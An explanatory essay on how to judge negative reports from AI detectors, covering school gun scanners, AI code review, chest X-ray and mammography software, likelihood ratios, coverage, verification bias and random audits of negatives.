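# Trusting an AI system's negative findings and claims of absence

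## What does an AI system claim when it reports that nothing is there?

A negative report is any output of an AI system, including silence, that states or implies that the system did not find what it was looking for. Such reports have become common now that AI systems monitor school camera footage for guns and check new code for bugs. A wrong negative report is much harder to notice than a false alarm.

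In October 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed a proposed change to a software team's code (a "pull request") and left the comment "Didn't find any major issues. Delightful!" The team's script held back any change on which Codex left an ordinary comment, so this favorable comment blocked the change. A developer with the username ammario (2025) rewrote the script to ignore such comments, since "they indicate the code is good", and the new version was merged two minutes after ammario switched on automatic merging.

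It was a sensible fix, but the comment took on a broader meaning in the process. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex flags only serious issues on GitHub, those graded P0 or P1. The comment therefore means that one automated pass found no issues of those grades, which is a much smaller claim than "the code is good".

### Four kinds of negative report

Some negative reports consist only of the absence of an alert. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that scans footage from a school's existing cameras for objects resembling firearms and sends an alert when it finds one. If it sends no alert, there is presumably no gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate inside Antioch High School in Nashville, where the district had installed the software, which sent no alert before the shooting. Musa reported in *This AI technology was supposed to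 detect guns in school* that the district attributed this to the shooter's position relative to the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, denied that the system had malfunctioned, saying that a camera has to "see" a gun before the software can detect it. The system did react to the guns of the police officers who came afterwards, the district's spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

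If Fraser is right, the silence meant that no camera had a view of a gun, which is a weaker claim than "there is no gun in the school". The difference is one of coverage, meaning how much of the question's scope the system examined.

Silence can also mean that the detector has failed. Anthropic sells a tool in which several AI agents examine a pull request together. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the tool's manual, explains that when a review runs out of time, the tool posts no findings and blocks nothing. The status line reads "Code review timed out", but a developer or script that looks only for findings can't distinguish this from a clean review.

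An explicit all-clear is a claim about one case, such as that a particular X-ray is normal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study in which ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian firm Oxipit, reported 9,821 chest X-rays as normal. In practice, those images would no longer go to a clinician for review. Because each report is about a specific image, someone can at least check it against the truth later.

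A reply of "not found" is a statement about the search. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant whether a folder of contracts contains a penalty clause, and the assistant replies that it found none. That reply is true even if the clause is on a scanned page the assistant could not read, or in a file it never opened.

An AI system makes its largest claim when it audits a whole object, such as a codebase or months of an AI agent's logs, and concludes that the object has no problem of a certain type. That conclusion combines many smaller negative findings, each of which could be wrong. Anthropic's Code Review works like a small audit. Each agent looks for a different class of bug, a verification step discards candidates that do not hold up, and if none remain, the status line shows that the tool detected no issues. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break a running product and do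 not look for missing tests, and customers can list files and categories to skip. A real bug may therefore go unreported because no agent looked for it, an agent overlooked it, or the verification step wrongly discarded it, and the developer sees the same status line in all three cases.

The four kinds are easily confused, mostly by the reader. Codex's comment had the form of a "not found", but Ammario called it an "all clear", and the rewritten script lets the change through as if an audit had approved it.

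### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases, such as bags at a door or scans in a hospital, contain a danger. The prevalence, which is the share of cases where the danger is present, is then 1%. A device examines all 10,000 cases and correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones.

| | Danger present | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
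| Negative report | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 10 in the second row are misses, or false negatives, where the danger was there and the device did not report it. The 990 are false alarms, or false positives. Medicine has long used this kind of table, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) sets out the standard measures that come from it. Filling in the table requires knowing the truth about every case, which in medicine means comparing the test with a "gold standard", a reference test that by definition makes no errors.

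| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real dangers that the device reports | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of real dangers that it does not report | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Specificity | Share of safe cases that it correctly passes | 8,910 of 9,900, or 90% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of negative reports that are correct | 8,910 of 8,920, or 99.89% |
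| False omission rate | Share of negative reports that are wrong | 10 of 8,920, or 0.11% |

Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and they raise an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Omnilert, whose staff review a possible weapon only if the software's estimate of the threat reaches a set level. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The 90% and 90% in the example therefore apply to only one threshold, and a different one would change the numbers in the table.

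The NPV is the most direct measure of how likely a negative report is to be correct, but a high NPV can easily make a device seem better than it is. The maker of this device could truthfully advertise that 99.89% of its all-clears are correct, even though it misses one danger in ten. The NPV is so high mainly because 99% of the cases were already safe, and it would fall if the prevalence rose.

A box with no sensor, wired to show "clear" every time, would be right in 9,900 of the 10,000 cases. Its accuracy of 99% is higher than that of the real device, which is right in only 9,000 (90 plus 8,910). The box also has an NPV of 99%, though its sensitivity is zero. The real device is still useful, because a negative report from it lowers the chance that a case is dangerous from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 892. That is about a ninefold reduction, but nobody could work it out from the device's NPV of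 99.89% without knowing the prevalence.

Published figures often cover only one part of the table. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports a study by Sung Eun Song of Korea University Anam Hospital and colleagues, who ran commercial AI software on the mammograms of 1,082 women already diagnosed with breast cancer. The software missed 14% of the women's 1,097 cancers, and radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers to be actionable. The study gives a miss rate but cannot give an NPV, because every woman in it had cancer and the table's "No danger" column is therefore empty.

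The ChestLink figures, by contrast, are false omission rates, which are shares of negative reports. Clinicians had reported some abnormality in 426 (4.3%) of the X-rays that the software called normal, and AuntMinnie reports that 15 of those disagreements, or 0.15% of the X-rays called normal, were clinically significant. The two rates differ almost thirtyfold depending on what counts as a miss. Comparing the 0.15% with the breast software's 14% would be meaningless, because the 14% is a share of cancers, not of negative reports.

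### How the two errors come to light

Omnilert's software has been accused of both a false alarm and a missed gun. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, it sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, who turned out to be holding a bag of Doritos. By 7:06, as Matthews recounts, school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. In Nashville, there was no alert to review, and the first sign that the system had missed a gun was the shooting.

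False alarms can still do harm. The Kenwood principal contacted the school's resource officer at 7:17 about the alert that colleagues had already cancelled, and according to a lawsuit by four students, police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed them. Still, the alarm had led people to check the images, and they found the error within two minutes. The failure to get the correction to everyone is a separate problem that can be fixed. When a system misses a gun, no alert prompts anyone to check. Even after the Nashville shooting, the parties disagree about what went wrong. Omnilert maintains that the gun was out of view, while an injured student's lawsuit, still unproven, alleges that the technology failed to identify it and that the company had not adequately disclosed its limits. Either way, it was a miss by the definition above, because the gun was there and the system did not report it.

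The school district in Utica, New York, installed weapons scanners from the company Evolv over the summer of 2022. That October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another with a knife that had come in past the scanners. The district investigated only after the stabbing, and BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* quotes its superintendent's conclusion that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Gizmodo reported that staff had since found three more knives on students whom the scanners had let through. Nobody knows how many knives went in and out before the stabbing, because a knife that spends the day in a backpack and goes home again leaves no record. The misses that people hear about are therefore mainly the ones that ended in harm.

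The district could see its false alarms immediately. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, school officials increased the scanners' sensitivity after the attack, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

The same lopsidedness appears in the statistics that organisations keep. Maryland's inspector general for education examined Omnilert's record in Baltimore County, where the software watches more than 7,000 cameras. Matthews cites the findings that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. Both figures cover only what the software flagged, so neither measures how many guns, if any, it missed.

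Anthropic's code reviewer collects feedback in a similar way. Each finding has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the tool. A missed bug produces no comment to rate, so tuning on ratings alone would favour a tool that raises few objections. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect but has no matching figure for missed bugs. That figure matters because the tool often reports nothing. Within Anthropic, only 31% of changes under 50 lines get any findings.

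Computer scientists model this predicament as "apple tasting", in which a learner goes through a pile of apples and can find out what each one is like only by biting into it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each item and sees the true answer only when it predicts 1. When it predicts 0, its record gets a star in place of the answer. A wrong 0 still counts as a mistake, but the learner is never told about it.

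Suppose there are 10,000 items of 100 types, with 100 items of each type, and the learner knows that at most one type is dangerous. If it saw the truth every time, it could pass everything until its first miss, which would reveal the dangerous type, so it would make at most one mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, passing everything teaches it nothing and may lead to 100 misses. To be sure, it has to raise an alarm once on every type, which means 100 false alarms if no type is dangerous. Devale and colleagues prove that for a broad class of problems, including ones built like this, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of items. This holds even though a perfect rule exists and the learner may examine the items in any order. The model also makes the learner's task easier by assuming that every alarm gets a check that reveals the truth.

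The known remedy is to check some of the cases that the system labels negative. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this for a classifier that predicts whether a rule of thumb disagrees with the truth. When the classifier predicts "agree", it "never finds out if it was wrong", so the training procedure picks some of those cases at random and looks up the truth anyway. Checking a random sample of negatives is also one way to estimate how many misses a system makes. However, people usually buy the system to avoid the effort of checking those cases.

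## When does finding nothing justify believing that nothing is there?

Someone who receives a negative report and cannot check it must still decide how far to believe it. Taken literally, the well-known saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" would make every negative report worthless. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used the saying in June 2002, when UN inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has evidence of any.

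Taken literally, it is also false. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, starts from the "argument from ignorance", which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has evidence for it. Textbooks usually list this as a fallacy, but Stephens credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with noticing that it works when there would be evidence if the claim were true. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, we can conclude that no bear has visited lately, but only because a bear would have left tracks.

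Most detectors fall somewhere in between, so Stephens restates the argument in probabilities. The main assumption is that an alarm is more likely when the danger is present than when it is absent. Silence is then more likely when the danger is absent, so it must lower the probability of danger. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, explains that the probability before looking is a weighted average of the probability after an alarm and the probability after silence. If an alarm would raise the probability, silence must lower it.

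As Stephens admits, this does not tell us how far the probability falls. It may fall very little. The website's example is gaps in the fossil record. A species can easily have existed without leaving a fossil that anyone would find, so in cases like that the saying is nearly true.

### How much a single negative report is worth

The size of the fall depends on two of the measures from the table of errors, sensitivity and specificity. The calculation is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99:

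odds after a negative report = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The top of the fraction is the miss rate. Statisticians call the whole fraction the likelihood ratio of a negative result. A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the report is as evidence that nothing is there.

For the device in that table, with 90% for both, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. At a prevalence of 1%, a negative report changes the odds of a weapon from 1:99 to 1:891, which is the 0.11% in the table. Suppose a guard has good reason to suspect a particular bag and puts the chance of a weapon at 30%. A negative report then changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:21, which leaves a chance of about 4.5%. The same report from the same device is about forty times as likely to be wrong for this bag.

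The box with no sensor has a ratio of 1/1, so its all-clears change nothing.

For most usable detectors, the negative likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the miss rate. With a 10% miss rate and 90% specificity, the ratio is 0.11. Halving the miss rate would halve the ratio, while raising specificity to 100% would only lower it to 0.10. Unlike the NPV, the ratio does not depend on prevalence, so a hospital can use a ratio measured at another hospital, provided that the dangers are about as hard to spot in both places.

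To use the formula, a person has to know how often the detector catches the danger (its detection power), whether it examined everything the question is about (its coverage), and how likely the danger was beforehand (the prior). A mistake about any of these can make a weak negative report look strong.

### Detection power

For decades, medical researchers have made the mistake of treating a clinical trial's failure to find a difference between two treatments as evidence that there is none. They call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference, but Altman and Bland (1995) pointed out in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that many of these trials were too small to detect one. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers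 were looking for existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

By convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result when there is no difference. So the likelihood ratio of this trial's negative result was 0.95/0.95, or 1, the same as for the box with no sensor. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their margin of error allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

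Altman and Bland also recount that such misreadings of "negative" trials long delayed the acceptance of clot-dissolving drugs as a treatment for heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other statistical tools, to biologists who want to show that an effect is absent. The researcher states in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything that large. A negative report from a detector can be just as specific, as in "no lump larger than a centimetre". Someone can test that claim, whereas a report of "no lump" leaves readers to guess what the detector could have seen.

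Detection power is zero if nobody looks. Stephens notes that a person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Likewise, a code review that times out and posts no findings would have posted none even if the code had bugs.

Detection power can also fall sharply when someone is hiding the evidence. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will then be bare whether or not a bear has been there, so bare snow is not evidence that there are no bears. Similarly, if security equipment is tested on knives that nobody tried to hide, the measured sensitivity may be far too high for knives that someone did try to hide.

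### The prior, and an NPV of 99.7%

A detector can look better than it is when the condition it looks for is rare, as a study at a hospital in Alicante, Spain, illustrates. In *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran ChestView, a commercial program from Gleamer, on 346 randomly selected chest X-rays from the emergency department and compared its results with the consensus of radiologists, which they took as the truth. Four of the patients had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

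| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative report | 1 | 338 | 339 |
| Total | 4 | 342 | 346 |

Of the program's 339 negative results for a collapsed lung, 338 were correct, a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Silva Afonso and colleagues call these negative results extremely reliable and consider it crucial to be able to rule out a collapsed lung, since some are fatal if doctors miss them.

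But the program missed one of the four patients with a collapsed lung. Someone who declared all 346 patients clear without looking at the X-rays would have been right 98.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.988, or about a quarter, so a negative report lowered the chance of a collapsed lung from 1.2% to 0.3%, a useful but modest reduction. In a trauma unit where 20% of patients had a collapsed lung, the same report would leave a chance of about 6%, or one in 17. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) attribute the 99.7% largely to low prevalence and warn against applying it to settings such as major trauma.

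Silva Afonso and colleagues concede that four cases are too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity, but they argue that the program's clinical value lies in its high NPV. A high NPV here doesn't show that the program is good at detecting collapsed lungs, because the NPV would be high even if the program missed most of them. The program found three of the four cases, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). At 19%, it would miss about four collapsed lungs in five, and its NPV in this emergency department would still be about 99%.

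Other evidence suggests that programs of this type detect more than three in four cases. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies that put their sensitivity at 87% and their specificity at 95%. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about one seventh for a negative report, and they are a much better basis for trusting such a report than the 99.7%.

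A starker case in the Alicante data got less attention. ChestView detected the mass in only seven of the 29 patients who had one in the central part of the chest. Its NPV for these masses was still 93.2%, but a negative report lowered the chance of such a mass only from 8.4% to 6.8%.

### Coverage

Sensitivity figures apply to the material that a detector examined. In the earlier example, a lawyer asks an AI assistant whether a folder contains a penalty clause. Suppose the folder holds four contracts, there is a 20% chance that one of them contains such a clause, and the clause is equally likely to be in any of the four. The assistant finds 90% of the penalty clauses in text it can read, and it never reports one that isn't there.

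If the assistant read all four contracts, its "not found" lowers the chance from 20% to 2.4%. If one contract was an unreadable scan, the chance falls only to 7.5%, and most of that remaining chance comes from the scan. A second, independent reading of the other three would lower it to about 6%, while getting the scan read would lower it to 2.4%. A lawyer who sees only the words "not found" cannot tell whether the assistant read all four contracts.

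The lawyer needs what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage", a notion that *The epistemology of absence-based inference* takes up. Roughly, a person has coverage of a subject if, for a high proportion of claims about it, relying on a certain source gives them evidence for a claim when, and only when, it is true. For example, a resident who reads the local newspaper every day and sees no report of a fire can infer that the town hall did not burn down last week. They can't infer the same about a neighbour's shed, because the newspaper might not report a shed fire.

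Database designers must choose how a program treats a statement that it cannot find in the database or derive from it. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats the statement as false, while under the open-world assumption it treats it as unknown. If an airline's timetable lists no Tuesday flight to Oslo, it is reasonable to conclude that there isn't one, because the airline enters every flight it runs. But if a patient's record lists no penicillin allergy, concluding that the patient has none could be a deadly mistake if nobody asked.

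Conventional business databases mostly use the closed-world assumption. Languages for combining facts from across the web, such as OWL, use the open-world one, because someone may still publish a missing fact. Neither assumption is correct in itself. Whether treating a gap as a "no" is justified depends on how people filled the database, which the database itself may not record.

A designer can also treat only part of a database as complete. If nurses ask every patient about penicillin but not about latex, a program can safely read a blank as "no" for penicillin but must read it as "unknown" for latex. A list of the files an AI system opened similarly shows which files its negative report covers. The lawyer could then treat the three readable contracts as searched and the scan as an open question.

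### Searching again

An obvious way to check a doubtful negative report is to run the search again. If a detector misses 10% of dangers and its runs are independent, two runs will both miss the same 1% of dangers, and three runs will all miss the same 0.1%.

If two runs of a detector are independent, a danger missed by the first run is no harder for the second to find than any other. Often, though, the runs are not independent. Suppose the detector misses 10% of dangers, and half of those are of a kind it can never detect, such as a weapon made of a material its sensor does not react to. Then 5% of all dangers will stay hidden however often the detector runs.

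| Negative runs | Dangers missed every time, if runs are independent | Dangers missed every time, if half the misses are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

The two detectors look identical after one run, but after three the difference is fiftyfold. If false alarms are independent in both cases, the guard who began with a 30% suspicion would be down to about 0.06% after three runs with the first detector, but only to 2.9% with the second. With the second detector, nearly all the benefit of repetition comes from the second run, and a tenth or hundredth run adds practically nothing.

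Repeating a check adds the least evidence when the software gives the same answer each time. Silva Afonso and colleagues ran ChestView twice on 49 chest X-rays, and for 48 of them it gave the same answer both times on whether there was any abnormality. This consistency is a sign of reliability, as they report, but it also means that a second run would seldom catch what the first one missed. The same worry applies to running one AI code reviewer repeatedly on the same code.

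A different reader may help more, but not necessarily by much. In Alicante, ChestView and the expert radiologist each found seven of the 29 central chest masses. If they found the same seven, together they missed 76% of the masses, as many as either missed alone. If they had missed masses independently, together they would have missed about 58%. The totals do not show whether the two found the same masses.

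Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a study in which an AI model and at least 73 radiologists read 540 screening mammograms. The AI had difficulty with mostly the same cases as the radiologists, with agreement of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But among the cancers of intermediate or high difficulty, the AI found 81% and the radiologists 68%, so it must have caught some that many of them missed.

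Repeating a search that had no power to find its target adds no evidence of absence, even if the runs are fully independent, because each run has a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplying those ratios still gives 1. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise large replication projects on related grounds. Some of these projects counted a replication as successful when neither the original study nor its repeat found a significant result, which researchers can nearly always achieve by making the studies small enough.

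The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how to reason from several failed searches without treating them as interchangeable. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Investigators knew that the wreckage lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. Search planes and ships saw no debris for almost six days. Two ships then spent 31 days listening for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and in April and May 2010 also failed, although the second began in a rectangle that oceanographers had given a 95% chance of containing the wreck.

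Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they turned these failures into a map. They scattered 75,000 equally weighted points over the circle, with more where the wreck seemed likelier to be before any search. For each failed search, they multiplied every point's weight by the estimated chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. This shifted weight from thoroughly searched water to the rest of the circle. The reasoning is the same as with the four contracts, except that the wreck was certainly somewhere in the circle.

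The beacon search was the hardest to interpret. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), working beacons would very probably have led the ships to the wreck, but a correct map must allow both for beacons that had failed and for working ones that the ships missed. If the beacons had failed, the ships could have sailed over the wreck any number of times and heard nothing, so 31 days of silence was much weaker evidence that the wreck was elsewhere than it seemed. In 2011, searchers guided by the new map used sonar, which does not depend on beacons, and found the wreckage within a week, near the centre of the circle.

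## How can misses be counted when nobody re-examines the negatives?

The value of a negative report depends mostly on the miss rate, but measuring that rate requires re-checking negative cases, which people rarely do. Doctors, for example, biopsy patients whose scans look abnormal and seldom biopsy the rest, so a hospital's records may contain hardly any confirmed misses even if its scanner misses a lot.

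### Verification bias

Accuracy figures drawn from such records have verification bias, because positive cases were followed up and most negative ones were not. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this with an invented programme in which 500 people are scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
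|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Doctors biopsied 75% of the people with abnormal scans but only 10% of those with normal scans. A researcher who counts only the biopsied people finds 55 cancers, 50 of them in people with abnormal scans, and reports a sensitivity of 91%. Most of the cancers that the scans missed are probably missing from this count, because so few people with normal scans had a biopsy.

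The usual correction comes from the researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. It takes the cancer rate among the biopsied people with a given scan result and applies that rate to everyone with the same result:

- abnormal scans: 50/75 × 100 ≈ 67 cancers
- normal scans: 5/40 × 400 = 50 cancers

The corrected sensitivity is 67/(67 + 50), or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. In the raw figures, the scan appeared to catch nearly every cancer but raise many false alarms. After the correction, it seldom raises a false alarm and misses more than four cancers in ten.

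The size of the change varies. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

Begg and Greenes assumed that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. This is often doubtful, because a doctor may well order a biopsy despite a normal scan if the patient has a lump. Suppose the 40 people in the example were chosen that way, and only 2% of the other 360 have cancer. Then the scan missed about 12 cancers rather than 50, and its true sensitivity is about 85%. The raw figure of 91% would be closer to the truth than the corrected one.

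A prostate cancer study shows how much the correction can depend on one person. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because a separate computer program had flagged something on his MRI scan. The correction applies his result to the other 220, so the estimated number of cancers among them can only be 0 or 220. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to give the reference test to a random sample of people who screen negative.

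Cronin and Vickers mainly object that the correction is very unstable when few misses are known. If biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 people with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants and no known misses, that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculate that a single miss would have cut that figure to 70%.

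If nobody checks any negatives, no formula can determine how many of them are misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Any set of checked alarms is compatible with every passed case being safe and also with every passed case being dangerous. A method that uses only the alarms receives the same data either way, so it must give the same answer. The only upper limit it can guarantee for the number of misses is therefore the number of passed cases.

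A large project in the Philippines used AI to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis but seldom gave laboratory tests to people whose X-rays the software had passed. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) discuss the project in *Beyond overall accuracy* and conclude that programmes like it cannot establish that a negative result is safe. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on what the analysts assumed about people without a confirmed status.

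### Auditing a random sample

If researchers check a random sample of the negatives, chance alone decides who gets checked, and the assumption behind the correction holds by design.

*Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a school screening programme that combined a manual examination with an AI system that scans the shape of the back. Of 5,026 students, 185 remained positive after a second screening, and X-rays confirmed a curved spine in 160 of them. The researchers also X-rayed 300 of the 4,841 students who had screened negative, and found two more cases. Since they X-rayed about one in 16 of the negatives, the programme probably missed about 32 cases in total. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 160/192, or 83%. Counting only the two misses they found would have given 160/162, or 99%.

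The 83% sensitivity estimate is still rough because it rests on only two misses. The 95% confidence interval for two misses in 300 is about 0.1% to 2.4%, which corresponds to between 4 missed students (98% sensitivity) and 116 (58% sensitivity).

Lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and software often decides which of several million documents a person will read. The documents left out are called the "null set", and elusion is the share of them that are relevant, also called the false omission rate. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the two sides fought bitterly about missing emails, and a court-appointed expert helped them agree on an order requiring the plaintiff to run an elusion test.

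Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend mixing a sample of the documents that the software rejected (the null set) with samples of those it selected. A reviewer then labels them all without knowing where each came from, since people judge a document differently if they know that the software rejected it.

Often the sample contains no misses at all, which does not mean that the whole pile contains none. If a share *p* of the negatives are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if an audit of *n* negatives finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the false omission rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. (Calculators that report a two-sided interval use about 3.7/*n* instead, which is how Grossman and Cormack get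 0.23% for a clean sample of 1,600.)

In the table of 10,000 cases, the device caught 90 dangers and gave 8,920 negative reports. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know how many dangers the device missed checks some of those reports and finds no errors.

| Negatives audited, all correct | Upper bound on false omission rate | Misses still possible | Miss rate, given 90 catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 89 | 50% |
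| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 9% |

A clean audit of 3,000 negative reports shows that at most about one negative report in a thousand is wrong. That still allows about 9 misses beside the 90 catches, a miss rate of about 9%. A clean audit of 300 cannot even show that the device catches most of the dangers. The box with no sensor also has a false omission rate of 1%, which is why Grossman and Cormack write that elusion, another name for this rate, "conveys no useful information" by itself. To estimate the miss rate, the auditor has to multiply the false omission rate by the number of negatives and compare the result with the number of dangers caught.

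Legal teams have often skipped this step. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that estimates elusion to within two percentage points. Two percentage points of the device's 8,920 negatives is 178 cases, which is more than the total number of dangers in the table.

The rule of three slightly overestimates the possible misses when the audit covers a large part of the pile, because the audited cases are known to be safe. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the exact method for a finite pile, which lowers the 9 possible misses to 7. They also prove that ruling out *m* or more misses in a pile of *N* negatives requires checking a number of them roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, even if each check can depend on the results of earlier ones. Ruling out a single miss with 95% confidence by random sampling means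 checking 95% of the pile, or 8,474 of the 8,920.

The device actually missed ten dangers, so an audit of 3,000 would find no misses less than 2% of the time and would typically find three. Three misses in 3,000 would suggest about nine in the whole pile, with an upper bound of about 20, which would mean a miss rate of up to 18%.

These calculations assume that the auditor always recognises a miss. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people living with tuberculosis patients in which the routine laboratory test found only 7 of 23 cases. If auditors used a test that weak, an audit of 3,000 negatives that found no misses would bound the false omission rate at about 0.33% instead of 0.1%, which would allow up to 29 misses.

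The sample also has to be fresh. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a developer who studies the misses from an audit and fixes the detector cannot use the same audit to certify the new version, because the developer has fitted that version to the sample.

Researchers have begun to audit language models this way. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, Claude Opus 5.5 decided from titles and abstracts which studies to exclude. An engineer who could not see the model's decisions then judged a random sample of 322 records. The sample included both records the model had kept and records it had excluded, so the miss rate could be calculated directly. The engineer judged 53 records relevant, and the model had excluded two of them, a miss rate of 3.8%. With only 53 relevant records, the true rate could be as high as about 13%.

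### Waiting for outcomes

Some misses come to light later. A tumour that a screening programme overlooks may cause symptoms months afterwards, and a cancer diagnosed between two screenings is called an interval cancer. Researchers can count such misses without extra tests by recording every negative result, waiting for a fixed period and looking up who has since been diagnosed with cancer.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, counted misses using at least 12 months of follow-up on 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read. They ran Mirai, an open-source program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, on the stored images. At one of the thresholds they tried, Mirai would have cleared 85,220 mammograms. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 223 of those cases, a false omission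 rate of 0.26%. But the whole collection contained only 864 cancers, so Mirai would have missed 26% of them.

The number of misses counted depends on the length of the wait. If a tumour was visible on the mammogram but grew so slowly that nobody diagnosed it within the year, the case counts as a correct negative. If a fast-growing tumour appeared after the mammogram, it counts as a miss, although there was nothing to see. With a longer wait, the count includes more of the slow tumours but also more of the new ones.

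Misses can also go uncounted because a cancer is usually diagnosed only when someone looks for it. Of the 223 cancers that Mirai would have cleared, 141 were in women whom the radiologists had called back for further tests. If a hospital let Mirai clear those mammograms, no radiologist would see them, and some of the 141 cancers would probably be diagnosed only after the 12 months were over. If that happened to half of them, the hospital would count about 152 misses among 793 known cancers, and Mirai's apparent miss rate would fall from 26% to 19%, even though the program was the same and the women were worse off.

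Follow-up also fails when patients are not tracked. Bernstein and colleagues left out women without complete follow-up, which skews the results unless those women were as likely as the others to have a missed cancer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had linked negative results to a cancer registry, while the other six counted only cancers found at screening. Similarly, the sensitivity reported for the skin-cancer program DERM in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) covers only lesions with a confirmed outcome.

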